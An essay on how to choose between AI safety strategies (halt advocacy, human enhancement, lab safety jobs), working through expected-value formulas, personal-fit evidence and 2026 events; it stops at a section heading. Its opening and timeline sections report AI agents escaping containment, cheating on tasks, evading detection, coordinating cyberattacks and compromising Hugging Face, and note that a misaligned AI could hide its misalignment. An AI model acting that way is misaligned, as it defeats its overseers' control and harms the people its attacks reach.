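# Choosing an AI safety strategy by one's own probabilities or by comparative advantage

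## Three strategies and three ways to choose between them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, and keeping it doing so as it grows more capable. The difficulty starts with training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI system until its output scores well on the tasks they set, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. From a good score they learn how the system behaved in training, but rather little about how it will behave in situations they did not foresee or when it can detect that nobody is checking. Researchers call such unintended behaviour misalignment. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described cases from mid-2026 in which AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried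 to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

People still disagree about how hard the problem is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, hold one of the bleakest views. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argued that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say that training gives developers little control over what a system ends up aiming at, and that a system much cleverer than its makers could prevent them from correcting it, so there would be no second attempt after the first serious failure. A person can end up close to this position without thinking alignment impossible, if they believe the solution will take decades and superintelligence only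 years. The timing matters a good deal to someone choosing a career, because other people's work can change how much time there is.

### What people in each strategy do

Halt advocacy means working towards a legal or international stop to the development of more powerful AI. Advocates draft bills, meet legislators' staff, brief journalists and organise petitions and protests. Those with technical training may work on verification, meaning ways for one country to check that another is not secretly training a large model. The work is useful only if governments agree to a stop and can enforce it, and if the stop lasts long enough for someone to use the time well. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is among the main proponents. Its open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Katja Grace (2026),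 in *Live disagreements with people around me*, answered two common worries about such a stop. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that there is little risk that a halted world would never start again.

Some advocates prefer quiet work within government, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". Insiders can point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI testing institute, and the safety requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act. None of these stopped anyone from building a stronger model, and the American gains proved fragile under the next president.

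Enhancement research is work on raising human intelligence, by genetic or other means, so that people can better solve alignment. Much of the daily work is statistics and laboratory biology. Because intelligence depends on thousands of DNA variants with tiny effects, one researcher may fit models that predict ability from large genetic databases, while another tests ways of selecting embryos or editing many genes safely. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement alongside a halt, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at their institute, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote it. A child conceived in 2027 will not be doing research much before 2050, so unless methods for adults arrive sooner, enhancement can help only if AI progress is slow or a halt succeeds. It also depends on the enhanced people working on alignment rather than on speeding up AI.

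A lab role here means a job, mainly in safety, at a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Someone in this role might design tests that catch a model cheating, study its internal workings, build monitors for AI agents, or write the risk assessment that managers read before a release. This work matters only if alignment is tractable in the time available and the company acts on what its safety staff find, even when that means losing money or its lead. The job must also do more good than the harm it does by helping the company race its rivals.

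Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known case for such companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can lead others to follow its example, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". As a small example, he says that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence when it leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up. His evidence that the influence outweighs the acceleration is largely his own reading of Anthropic's record, which an outsider may read differently.

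Safety advocates argued over this in the autumn of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a split between convincing developers to stop advancing capabilities and keeping the most responsible developers in front. One camp recommends SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which holds that a worker who thinks a company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain why to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed making this the main strategy. He still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* while disagreeing with nearly everything else in his argument. But Alexander also wants to keep open a fallback in which careful companies get ahead, use their lead to work on safety and release as late as they dare. *Contra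 Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the website of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies that this amounts to the same plan as open racing, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The strategies can also overlap in one plan. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposed that a single company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its competitors do not follow. The lab's own employees would carry out a limited halt, and its safety researchers would have more colleagues and more time.

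### How the ground moved in 2026

The prospects of a halt, which bear on all of this, changed quickly during the year. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later and were not calling for a slowdown now. They appealed to Washington because competition made each company unwilling to slow down alone.

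By September the tone was sharper. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a resignation announced on 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). Within days Amodei published a call to slow down, and other major developers backed it (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). On 8 October Bengio addressed an open letter to the companies' staff, *If you prioritize safety,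 leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Governments have so far done less than the companies' words might suggest. On 29 September President Trump hosted the heads of the industry at the White House, and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The United States and China opened a dialogue on AI the same month, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline between them for reporting incidents. It is uncertain whether the two could go further. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual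 restraint is the rational choice for each country. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is less hopeful, forecasting that rapid global progress may become politically possible only after a crisis.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation in the United States much more likely after large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, though he did not think AI had decided many votes. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres, and Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity. That would slow AI somewhat, whatever the voters' reasons.

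At the end of November Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. In the essay proposing them, Amodei also calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The inspectors and international agreements he wants for pacing would also be useful for a halt, but he is asking for them in order to keep building. By December 2026 a slowdown had become a mainstream proposal, but a halt had not.

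### Three rules of choice

People in AI safety give three kinds of advice about how to pick a job.

One way to choose is to follow your own credence, which is the probability you assign to a claim being true. Someone with a credence of one in ten would consider odds of nine to one against the claim fair. The simplest version of this advice is to work on whichever strategy you think is most likely to succeed. More careful versions also count leverage, which is how much a year of one person's work changes the outcome if a given scenario is the real one, and combine it with credence in an expected-value calculation. Following your own credence is appealing because people tend to work harder and notice more when they believe in the plan. But a plan's chance of success can be very different from one person's effect on that chance.

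Other advisers start from personal fit, meaning how productive a person would be in a job relative to others likely to take it. An excellent programmer has little personal fit for a post if the next applicant is just as good, while a decent public speaker may have a lot in a campaign that has no speakers. This advice is convenient because a person can follow it without deciding how hard alignment is, a question experts have not settled.

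The remaining advice is to take a portfolio approach, which means working out the best spread of people over the strategies and then choosing the job that moves the community towards it. This approach assumes crowding, meaning that each additional worker adds less value as more people pursue the same strategy. For example, the hundredth person to test a model for cheating will usually find less than the fifth did.

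A person's single-player advantage is the job in which they would have the most impact if everyone else's choices stayed fixed. Their comparative advantage is the job they should take when the group can rearrange itself to get the most from all its members. Suppose the best researcher in a small group is also the only member who can talk to a senator. If the others can do the research adequately, that person's comparative advantage is in politics, even if they would do the most good in research were nobody else to change jobs.

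Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, has spent eight years training large language models. A frontier company has offered her a post on its safety team, where she would be among the strongest researchers. She puts the chance that anyone will solve alignment in time, at the present pace, at one in ten. She thinks a halt is also unlikely, but a better bet. She has never worked in politics and is a poor public speaker. Her community has hundreds of people in lab roles, a smaller but growing number in halt advocacy, and a couple of dozen in enhancement research. The enhancement researchers badly need someone to build better statistical models of genetic data.

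Ruth's beliefs about AI are the same in all three cases, but each way of choosing leads her to different work. If she follows her credence, she turns the company down and becomes a halt advocate, probably a mediocre one at first. If she follows her personal fit, she takes the lab role and works on a project she expects to fail nine times in ten. If she fills the gap, and agrees that enhancement deserves more than a couple of dozen people, she works on genomes. That would use part of her training, but the strategy probably needs somebody else to win a halt first.

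Ruth may also need to reconsider her estimate of one in ten. It is her independent impression, which is what she would believe on the arguments alone, before adjusting for what others believe. Several researchers she respects put the chance nearer one in two. If she counts their opinions as evidence, she may arrive at an all-things-considered view of three in ten, and the lab role could then be the better choice on credence as well as on fit. The gap she is trying to fill could also shift to lab roles if many safety researchers take Bengio's advice and leave the frontier companies. If she were still trying to fill the gap, she would then have a reason to take a lab job despite that advice.

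## Choosing by one's own probabilities

Ruth chose halt advocacy by asking which plan was most likely to work, but she didn't ask how much her joining would change a plan's chances. If a plan has a 90% chance of success with or without her, joining it achieves nothing. If another has only a 5% chance, but her work would raise that to 5.01%, she should prefer it. Her working years are limited, so she should spend them where they change the outcome most.

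### The calculation

The calculation starts from scenarios, meaning different ways the world might be that affect whether a given kind of work pays off. For each scenario, Ruth multiplies her credence in it by the leverage of one more worker there. She adds up the results and multiplies the total by her personal fit:

Value of a strategy = personal fit × the sum, over all scenarios, of (credence × leverage)

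Leverage here means how much a typical worker would achieve, measured in a common unit such as the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe. A person with a fit of 2 would achieve twice as much. If she would displace somebody nearly as good, she should count only the difference between them.

Omar, a hypothetical policy analyst who can also program, gives 5% to a world where a halt is attainable and 30% to a world where alignment is solvable in time. In this example, he would be equally good at halt advocacy and alignment work at a lab, and a year of either would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 in the world where it can succeed. The lab role is then worth 0.30 × 1/100,000, or three in a million, and halt advocacy is worth 0.05 × 1/100,000, or half of one in a million. The lab role is worth six times as much, and the ratio would be the same if the reduction were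 a hundred times larger or smaller for both jobs.

A year of work probably doesn't do equal good in each role's favourable world. Suppose a year of advocacy does four times as much good in a world where a halt is attainable as a year of lab work does in the world that favours it. The lab role still has the higher expected value, by six to four. If Omar is also twice as good at advocacy as at lab work, leverage times fit is eight times greater for advocacy, and advocacy has the higher expected value, by eight to six. He can reach this answer without acting as if a halt were likely, because the calculation already includes the 5% probability.

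In general, a person should choose strategy A over strategy B when

(leverage of A × fit for A) ÷ (leverage of B × fit for B) > credence in B's scenario ÷ credence in A's scenario

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which for Omar is 30 ÷ 5, or six. This short version works only if each strategy is useful in a single scenario. If Omar thinks lab research would be half as useful in the world with an attainable halt as in the world with solvable alignment, he must add half of 5% to the 30%, which raises the break-even ratio to six and a half.

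"Attainable" means that enough work could bring a halt about, not that one will happen. If governments were certain to stop AI development anyway, one more advocate would add nothing. A forecast that a halt has a 10% chance of happening therefore can't go straight into the formula. It could mean a 20% chance that a halt is attainable and a 50% chance that advocates would win if it is, or a 50% chance that it is attainable and a 20% chance that they would then win. The effect of one more advocate might be quite different in these two cases.

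The same mistake is easy to make with alignment. People who think AI poses little danger are the most confident that alignment will go well, but under the formula they have the least reason to take a lab role, because they see little risk left to remove.

A related mistake is to estimate one's own impact by dividing a field's achievement by the number of people in it. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) gave the alignment community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, then divided by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 researchers would have an 8% chance and 1,000 would have 10%. The average researcher in the larger group contributes 0.01 percentage points, but each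 of the second 500 added only 0.004. A newcomer should therefore use 0.004 percentage points or less.

### Estimates that could fill in the formula

"Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk" (October 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, gives one of the few sets of estimates that connect political effort to risk. Plan D is roughly the present world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong, well-enforced international agreement and a slowdown. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

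That revision makes advocacy for Plan A less valuable. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A reduces risk by 38 percentage points on the earlier numbers and by 26 on the later ones. If a year of Omar's advocacy raised the chance of Plan A by one in 10,000, the expected reduction in risk would fall from 0.0038 to 0.0026 percentage points, or by about a third, even though his influence over governments had not changed.

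Plan A would also slow AI development rather than fully halt it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while development continues under inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, distinguished it in an interview with Lawfare, a legal publication, from "Plan S", which would shut everything down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published another interview with him, report that the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. His estimate of Plan A's chances was shifting within about a month of publication, and he told Lawfare that the lab employees' petition in July had greatly encouraged him.

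Kokotajlo does not expect anyone to solve alignment in time, and he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. His main reason is that developers lack fast and reliable feedback. A misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the worst failures and fix them as they appear. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run. He doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone even in a decade, but he thinks a few years of work by human-level AI researchers might be enough if those systems were in fact aligned.

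If he is right, the two scenarios in Omar's sum are not independent. Alignment may be solvable only with a halt, in which case some of the value of today's lab research depends on other people winning a political campaign.

Forecasters outside the field have given far lower estimates of the danger. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, by a first-year university student, cites a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues on a tournament of 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting real events) and 80 domain experts. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Greenblatt's 45% is over a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. The comparison is loose, because an AI takeover might not kill everyone and the tournament took place before the agent escapes of 2026. Still, someone who trusts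 the superforecasters will see far less risk for any of the three strategies to reduce than someone who trusts Greenblatt.

Estimates of leverage are scarcer and vary even more. The student built a calculator for the value of one more safety researcher and found that nobody had measured how much safety research reduces risk. The default setting, a 5% relative cut in risk for each doubling of all past research, came from a range that a commenter suggested on an online forum. Depending on that assumption, the whole field of about 1,100 people might be cutting the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. The calculator also assumes that 30% of a new researcher's work would otherwise go undone, a figure the student describes as a judgment call.

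In a correction to *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the student admitted not knowing where the default risk figure of 0.75% came from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The calculator is still useful for seeing which inputs matter, but its main result, equivalent to donating about $5 million a year to global health charities, deserves little weight.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has an even wider spread, this time among one author's guesses. In the pessimistic case, 20 years of work by the whole field gives a 1% chance of cutting risk by 1%. In the middle case, five years of work gives a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. The expected cut is 250 times larger in the middle case, or 1,000 times larger per year of work.

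The available evidence on advocacy is mixed. The head of CeSIA cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from "somewhat opposed" to slightly less opposed. A half-hour meeting with a busy official probably does no better. On the other hand, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts roughly 200 full-time researchers in US AI governance against 56 advocates, and argues that the decisions rest with perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, most of whom have never had a serious conversation about the risk. In Canada, a single campaigner, Samuel Buteau of ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence.

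The hearings suggest that one person can strongly influence what a legislature discusses. How much they raised the chance of an enforceable international stop is unknown. The head of CeSIA concedes that the effects of advocacy are "mostly illegible", and warns readers to discount the whole argument because it comes from someone who runs a think tank doing this kind of work. Much of that work also aims at ordinary regulation, so Omar can't use it to directly measure the leverage of halt advocacy.

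Leverage can also be negative. A reader told the student that the calculator's biggest gap was that it ignored the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of staff cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it adds 10%, which lowers the expected cut from 10% to 8%. Advocates face a similar problem. Kokotajlo worries that if an agreement collapsed after some years, companies would resume the race with far more computing power. He roughly guesses that a hundredfold increase would make research ten times faster. Plan A therefore provides for destroying the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down, and an advocate who wins a slowdown without such a safeguard may have achieved less than it seems.

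### Timelines and enhancement research

Scenarios also differ in how much time remains, which affects enhancement research more than the other two strategies. A common view in AI safety is that people should act as though powerful AI will come soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case and it is more dangerous. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this view in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is.

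They accept both points about short timelines but add others on the opposite side. With more time, the people working on AI safety can train colleagues, save money and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's support, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. If advanced AI arrives later, governments would probably also have more warning, and safety researchers might have a longer period in which they could hire human-level AI workers. But extra help would be less needed in that case, because governments and others would have had years to take up the problem.

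Preventing a takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows. MacAskill and Taylor's more original point is that this value may depend on when the danger arrives. They each guessed the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other global catastrophes, of leaving power with people whose values are good enough, and of avoiding serious errors afterwards. Taylor's guesses multiply to 0.21 for the 2027 world, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's to 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

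Taylor's figures are roughly three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about the values of whoever ends up in charge. Only the ratios between the worlds matter for choosing a job, and the two authors' ratios are closer. Both think the 2035 world is worth the most, about 30–50% more than the 2027 world. So a person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should favour the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

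Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would meet that threshold, since skilled people would be the scarce resource in a short race. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend very large sums well quickly. MacAskill and Taylor do not trust their numbers much. They say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day, and they regard the method as more important than the result. That seems right, because the gap between the 2027 and 2035 estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about leverage, and a person's credence in each timeline could easily outweigh that gap.

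All this seems at first to support enhancement research, which takes time. Forethought notes that slow strategies are most valuable on long timelines and that people can't always postpone such work without losing something. A geneticist who expects AI to arrive soon may still be right to prepare for the less likely case that it arrives late.

But enhancing children takes longer than even the latest of the three worlds allows, and Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Even a slowdown as long as the one in Plan A's scenario would be too short, since a child conceived in 2027 would be about 13 when superintelligence arrived at the end of 2040. Plan A does allow governments to extend the pause if alignment remains unsolved, in which case enhanced researchers might be valuable.

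A geneticist might give 10% to a world where superintelligence comes late enough for enhanced people to help, and 90% to an earlier arrival. If lab work paid off only in the early world, the product of leverage and fit in the formula would have to be nine times as large for enhancement as for lab work. But lab work done now may also help in the late world. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to long ones, and that transfer in the other direction tends to be worse. If lab work is worth one unit in the early world and half a unit in the late one, its expected value is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.95 units. Enhancement would then have to be worth more than 9.5 units in the late world to be the better choice.

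A multiple of that size isn't absurd. Only a couple of dozen people work on enhancement in Ruth's community, and a generation of much abler scientists could contribute a great deal to a problem that everyone else had failed to solve for 25 years. MacAskill and Taylor both rate the 2045 world well below the 2035 one, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments, China's in particular, to have more influence by then. That reason applies to a world where AI progress is slow and the competition continues, but much less to one where the powers have agreed to stop. So a geneticist who expects the extra decades to come from a halt should not simply copy their discount for late worlds.

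### How far errors in the inputs change the answer

The break-even ratio depends on the proportions between probabilities, so a small error in a small probability can change it a lot. The table keeps Omar's 30% for alignment and varies only the probability he gives to a halt being attainable.

| Credence that a halt is attainable | How many times greater leverage × fit must be for advocacy to win |
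|---|---|
| 1% | 30 |
| 2% | 15 |
| 5% | 6 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 1.5 |

Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 2% or at 5%, but if Omar goes from 5% to 2%, the bar for advocacy rises from 6 to 15. A three-point drop in his credence about alignment, from 30% to 27%, lowers the bar only from 6 to 5.4.

Groups of forecasters have trouble with this range too. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), a page about large training runs and safety, the community estimated a 2.5% chance that one of the three would announce such a pause before 2026. A play-money market on the same question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, showed 12%. The two figures may come from different days, and a pause by one company is far less than a halt. But if Omar were unsure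 which of two such figures to trust for his own question, his bar could be 12 or 2.5.

The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause, is less concerned about such differences. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a plan is probably too fragile to work on if every small update to a forecast changes whether it is worth pursuing. The break-even ratio shows when it is safe to ignore small updates. If Omar believes that leverage times fit is 40 times greater for advocacy, any credence above 0.75% that a halt is attainable favours advocacy, and he can stop reading forecasts. If he believes the multiple is seven, a drop in that credence from 5% to 4% is enough to make the lab role the better choice. A campaigner who finds forecasts irrelevant is in effect claiming a very high multiple and should be able to justify it.

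Leverage is usually harder to estimate than likelihood. The estimates of Plan A's chances span a factor of four, while the guesses about the effect of safety research span factors of 100 to 1,000. This is partly because forecasts about a treaty or a pause eventually come true or fail, so forecasters can check their accuracy and improve. But nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular researcher's work, so people can be badly wrong about their own leverage for an entire career.

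Some parts of leverage are easier to see. An applicant can find out how many people already work on a problem, whether a team has been unable to fill a post for a year, or whether any campaigner has ever visited a given ministry. They might then know the local effect of their work better than the chance of a halt. But they still can't see how that local effect, such as a hearing or a better test for cheating, would change the risk of catastrophe.

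When leverage is very uncertain, the highest guess can also dominate the expected value. Suppose Omar thinks that leverage times fit for advocacy, compared with the lab role, is equally likely to be 0.3, 3 or 30. The lab role is better in two of the three cases, since the bar for advocacy is 6. But the average is 11.1, so on expected value he should choose advocacy. If he lowers his top guess from 30 to 15, the average drops to 6.1 and the two jobs are practically tied. His choice then depends on a number for which he has no evidence, and someone who always followed such averages would tend to choose the work they understood least. It seems wiser for him to ask what would have to be true for the multiple to be 30, and to lower the guess sharply if he can't answer.

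Ruth is in an easier position than Omar. She gives alignment a 10% chance of success and thinks a halt is somewhat more likely, with about a 15% chance that one is attainable. Those probabilities alone favour advocacy, but the break-even ratio is only 1.5. If the two jobs have similar leverage, the lab role is the better choice as long as she is more than 1.5 times as good at safety research as at campaigning. She would be among the strongest researchers on the team and is a poor public speaker, and gaps in productivity can be large. In figures the student cites for Norwegian universities, the more prolific half of researchers produced almost 85% of the output. The leverage may not be similar, given how few advocates there are. But she can learn more about her own abilities from trying each job for a few months than she is likely to learn about the prospects of a treaty.

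## How far personal fit can outweigh a probability estimate

If advocacy and the lab role have equal leverage, Ruth would have to be 1.5 times as well suited to the lab as to advocacy to choose the lab, and Omar would have to be six times as well suited to advocacy as to the lab to choose advocacy. Whether gaps that large are realistic depends on how much people's performance differs in the same work.

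The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Personal fit* expresses fit as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other likely candidates, so a fit of 1 is typical. Because fit multiplies everything else in the formula, doubling it has the same effect as doubling a credence. Fit affects a choice between two jobs only through the ratio of the person's fits for them, so it doesn't help someone choose if they would be twice as good as the other candidates at both.

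### How much workers differ

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimates how much output varies between workers in the same job. The standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical worker is from the average) was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex jobs, which include law and medicine. These figures are corrected for measurement error and for the narrower range of ability that remains after hiring. A worker one standard deviation above average therefore produces about 2.8 times as much as a worker one below in a complex job, and about 1.5 times as much in a simple job.

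*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) reported much larger differences. It used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each sample, it tested whether the better fit was a normal (bell-shaped) curve or a Pareto curve, in which a few people account for much of the total. Researchers were measured by the number of papers they had published in their field's top five journals over nine and a half years. Across 490,185 researchers in 54 fields, the Pareto curve fitted better in every field. In agriculture, 460 researchers had ten or more papers, compared with the 35 or so that a normal curve predicted.

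Beck and colleagues (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme results might come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis had used, and set out seven conditions that a measure of performance should meet. The journal counts, for instance, leave out every researcher who published nothing in a top journal. The choice of measure also matters in basketball. O'Boyle and Aguinis included NBA players' career points, which depend heavily on how long a player lasts, while Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute on court and found no heavy tail.

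Another problem is that O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two curves, so the better one may still be wrong. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a summary by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that a log-normal curve usually fits such data better than a Pareto curve, and that researchers often can't tell the two apart. It recommends asking what share of the total the top 1% or 10% produce.

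*How much does performance differ between people?*, a review by Daniel and Todd, estimates the top performers' share of output in many fields. The top 1% of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator held over 80% of the group's market value. The top 1% of scientists with long careers received about 7% of citations but wrote only 4.0% of papers. That share of papers is barely more than the 3.7% of output from the top 1% in jobs such as cooking, although statisticians would call only the distribution of papers heavy-tailed.

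Multiples of the median are more useful for individuals. The table gives them for a person who just makes it into the top tenth or the top hundredth. The "ability factor" comes from a 2016 study of 2,887 physicists by Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled each paper's citations as the product of luck and a constant specific to the author.

| Measure | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs | 1.2 | 1.4 |
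| Output in jobs of medium complexity | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Scientists' ability factor | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Papers over a scientific career | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Citations over a scientific career | 3.1 | 7.5 |

After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that predictable differences between people are extreme. They still believe that some software engineers produce ten times as much as others. But they cite only weak evidence for this, including an unsourced Netflix slide and a Google executive's remark about a 300-fold difference in value.

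In the discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?*, one reader doubted that the top 1% of successful novelists are 25 times more talented than the median, even though they stay on the bestseller list over 25 times longer. A small edge is enough to produce such a gap in a market where the winner takes most of the sales, and citations work in a similar way. Another reader observed that if a funder backs the second-best researcher, the work is probably not much worse, even if the best would have received a thousand more citations.

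That objection applies to Ruth. If she finds a flaw in a monitoring system a month before a colleague would have, she has contributed a month's head start, but she would be cited for the whole discovery. Citation counts therefore probably overstate fit, and the spread that Hunter and colleagues found in complex jobs is a safer starting point.

### What carries over to the three strategies

The evidence is most relevant to lab roles, since much of it concerns scientists. In O'Boyle and Aguinis' data, the standard deviation of the number of papers per author was 77% of the average in computer science, 113% in robotics, and 127% in genetics, the field closest to enhancement research. But authors in each of these fields averaged fewer than two papers, so one or two extra make a person look exceptional. Sinatra and colleagues found the same general pattern in biology and neuroscience as in physics,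 although they excluded everyone who had left science early.

For halt advocacy, the available studies are only distant substitutes, since none measured how good people are at changing an official's mind about AI. O'Boyle and Aguinis measured politicians by how often they won elections or how long they stayed in office, and a Pareto curve fitted better than a normal curve in 31 of 42 samples. In the US House of Representatives, 173 members had served more than 13 terms, where a normal curve predicted no more than 13. But long service may reflect a safe seat, and the samples leave out candidates who never won. Hunter and colleagues found that performance varied considerably more in sales than in other work. This may be better evidence, since campaigners also have to persuade people.

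One person's fit for two jobs also tends to differ less than two people's performance in the same job. Someone who is good at one demanding job is often good at another, because both draw on the same intelligence and effort. Suppose performance is log-normally distributed with the 48% spread of complex jobs, and a person's performance in the two jobs has a correlation of 0.5. About a third of people would then have a fit for one job at least 1.6 times their fit for the other, and about one in twenty would have a ratio of at least 2.5. With a spread as wide as that of career citations, these ratios would be 2.4 and 5.7.

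### When fit changes the answer

A threefold difference in fit can reverse a twofold difference in credence but not a tenfold one. Suppose a biologist gives 40% to the scenario that favours lab work and 20% to the one that favours enhancement research, with equal leverage in each. If she is three times as good at enhancement research, multiplying credence by fit gives 0.6 for enhancement and 0.4 for lab work, so enhancement is the better choice. If she gave the enhancement scenario only 4%, its score would fall to 0.12 and lab work would be better.

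Ruth's break-even ratio of 1.5 is well within the ordinary range of fit, but Omar's ratio of six is outside it. Even with the wide spread of citations, only about one person in forty would have a ratio that large in the direction he needs. He could still end up in advocacy, but probably because he thought it had more leverage.

Credences can differ tenfold only when at least one is small. If a person gives at least 25% to each of two mutually exclusive scenarios, the ratio between them can't exceed three, and fit has a good chance of deciding which one to work on. But a person who gives alignment a 1% chance and an attainable halt 15% would need to be over 15 times as good at lab work as at work toward a halt to prefer the lab, and no spread in the table is close to that large.

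Disagreements between people can be much larger, like the one between Greenblatt and the superforecasters over the size of the danger. That disagreement matters a great deal for deciding whether to work on AI at all, but it affects all three strategies together and might not change their ranking.

Large differences in leverage between strategies can outweigh personal fit, just as large differences in probability can. Michael Dickens argued in a 2020 EA Forum post that personal fit is unimportant if causes differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness. But the wide range of guesses about leverage in AI safety reflects how little people know about each strategy. It doesn't show that one strategy is hundreds of times better than another, or which one it would be.

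### How well a person can know their fit

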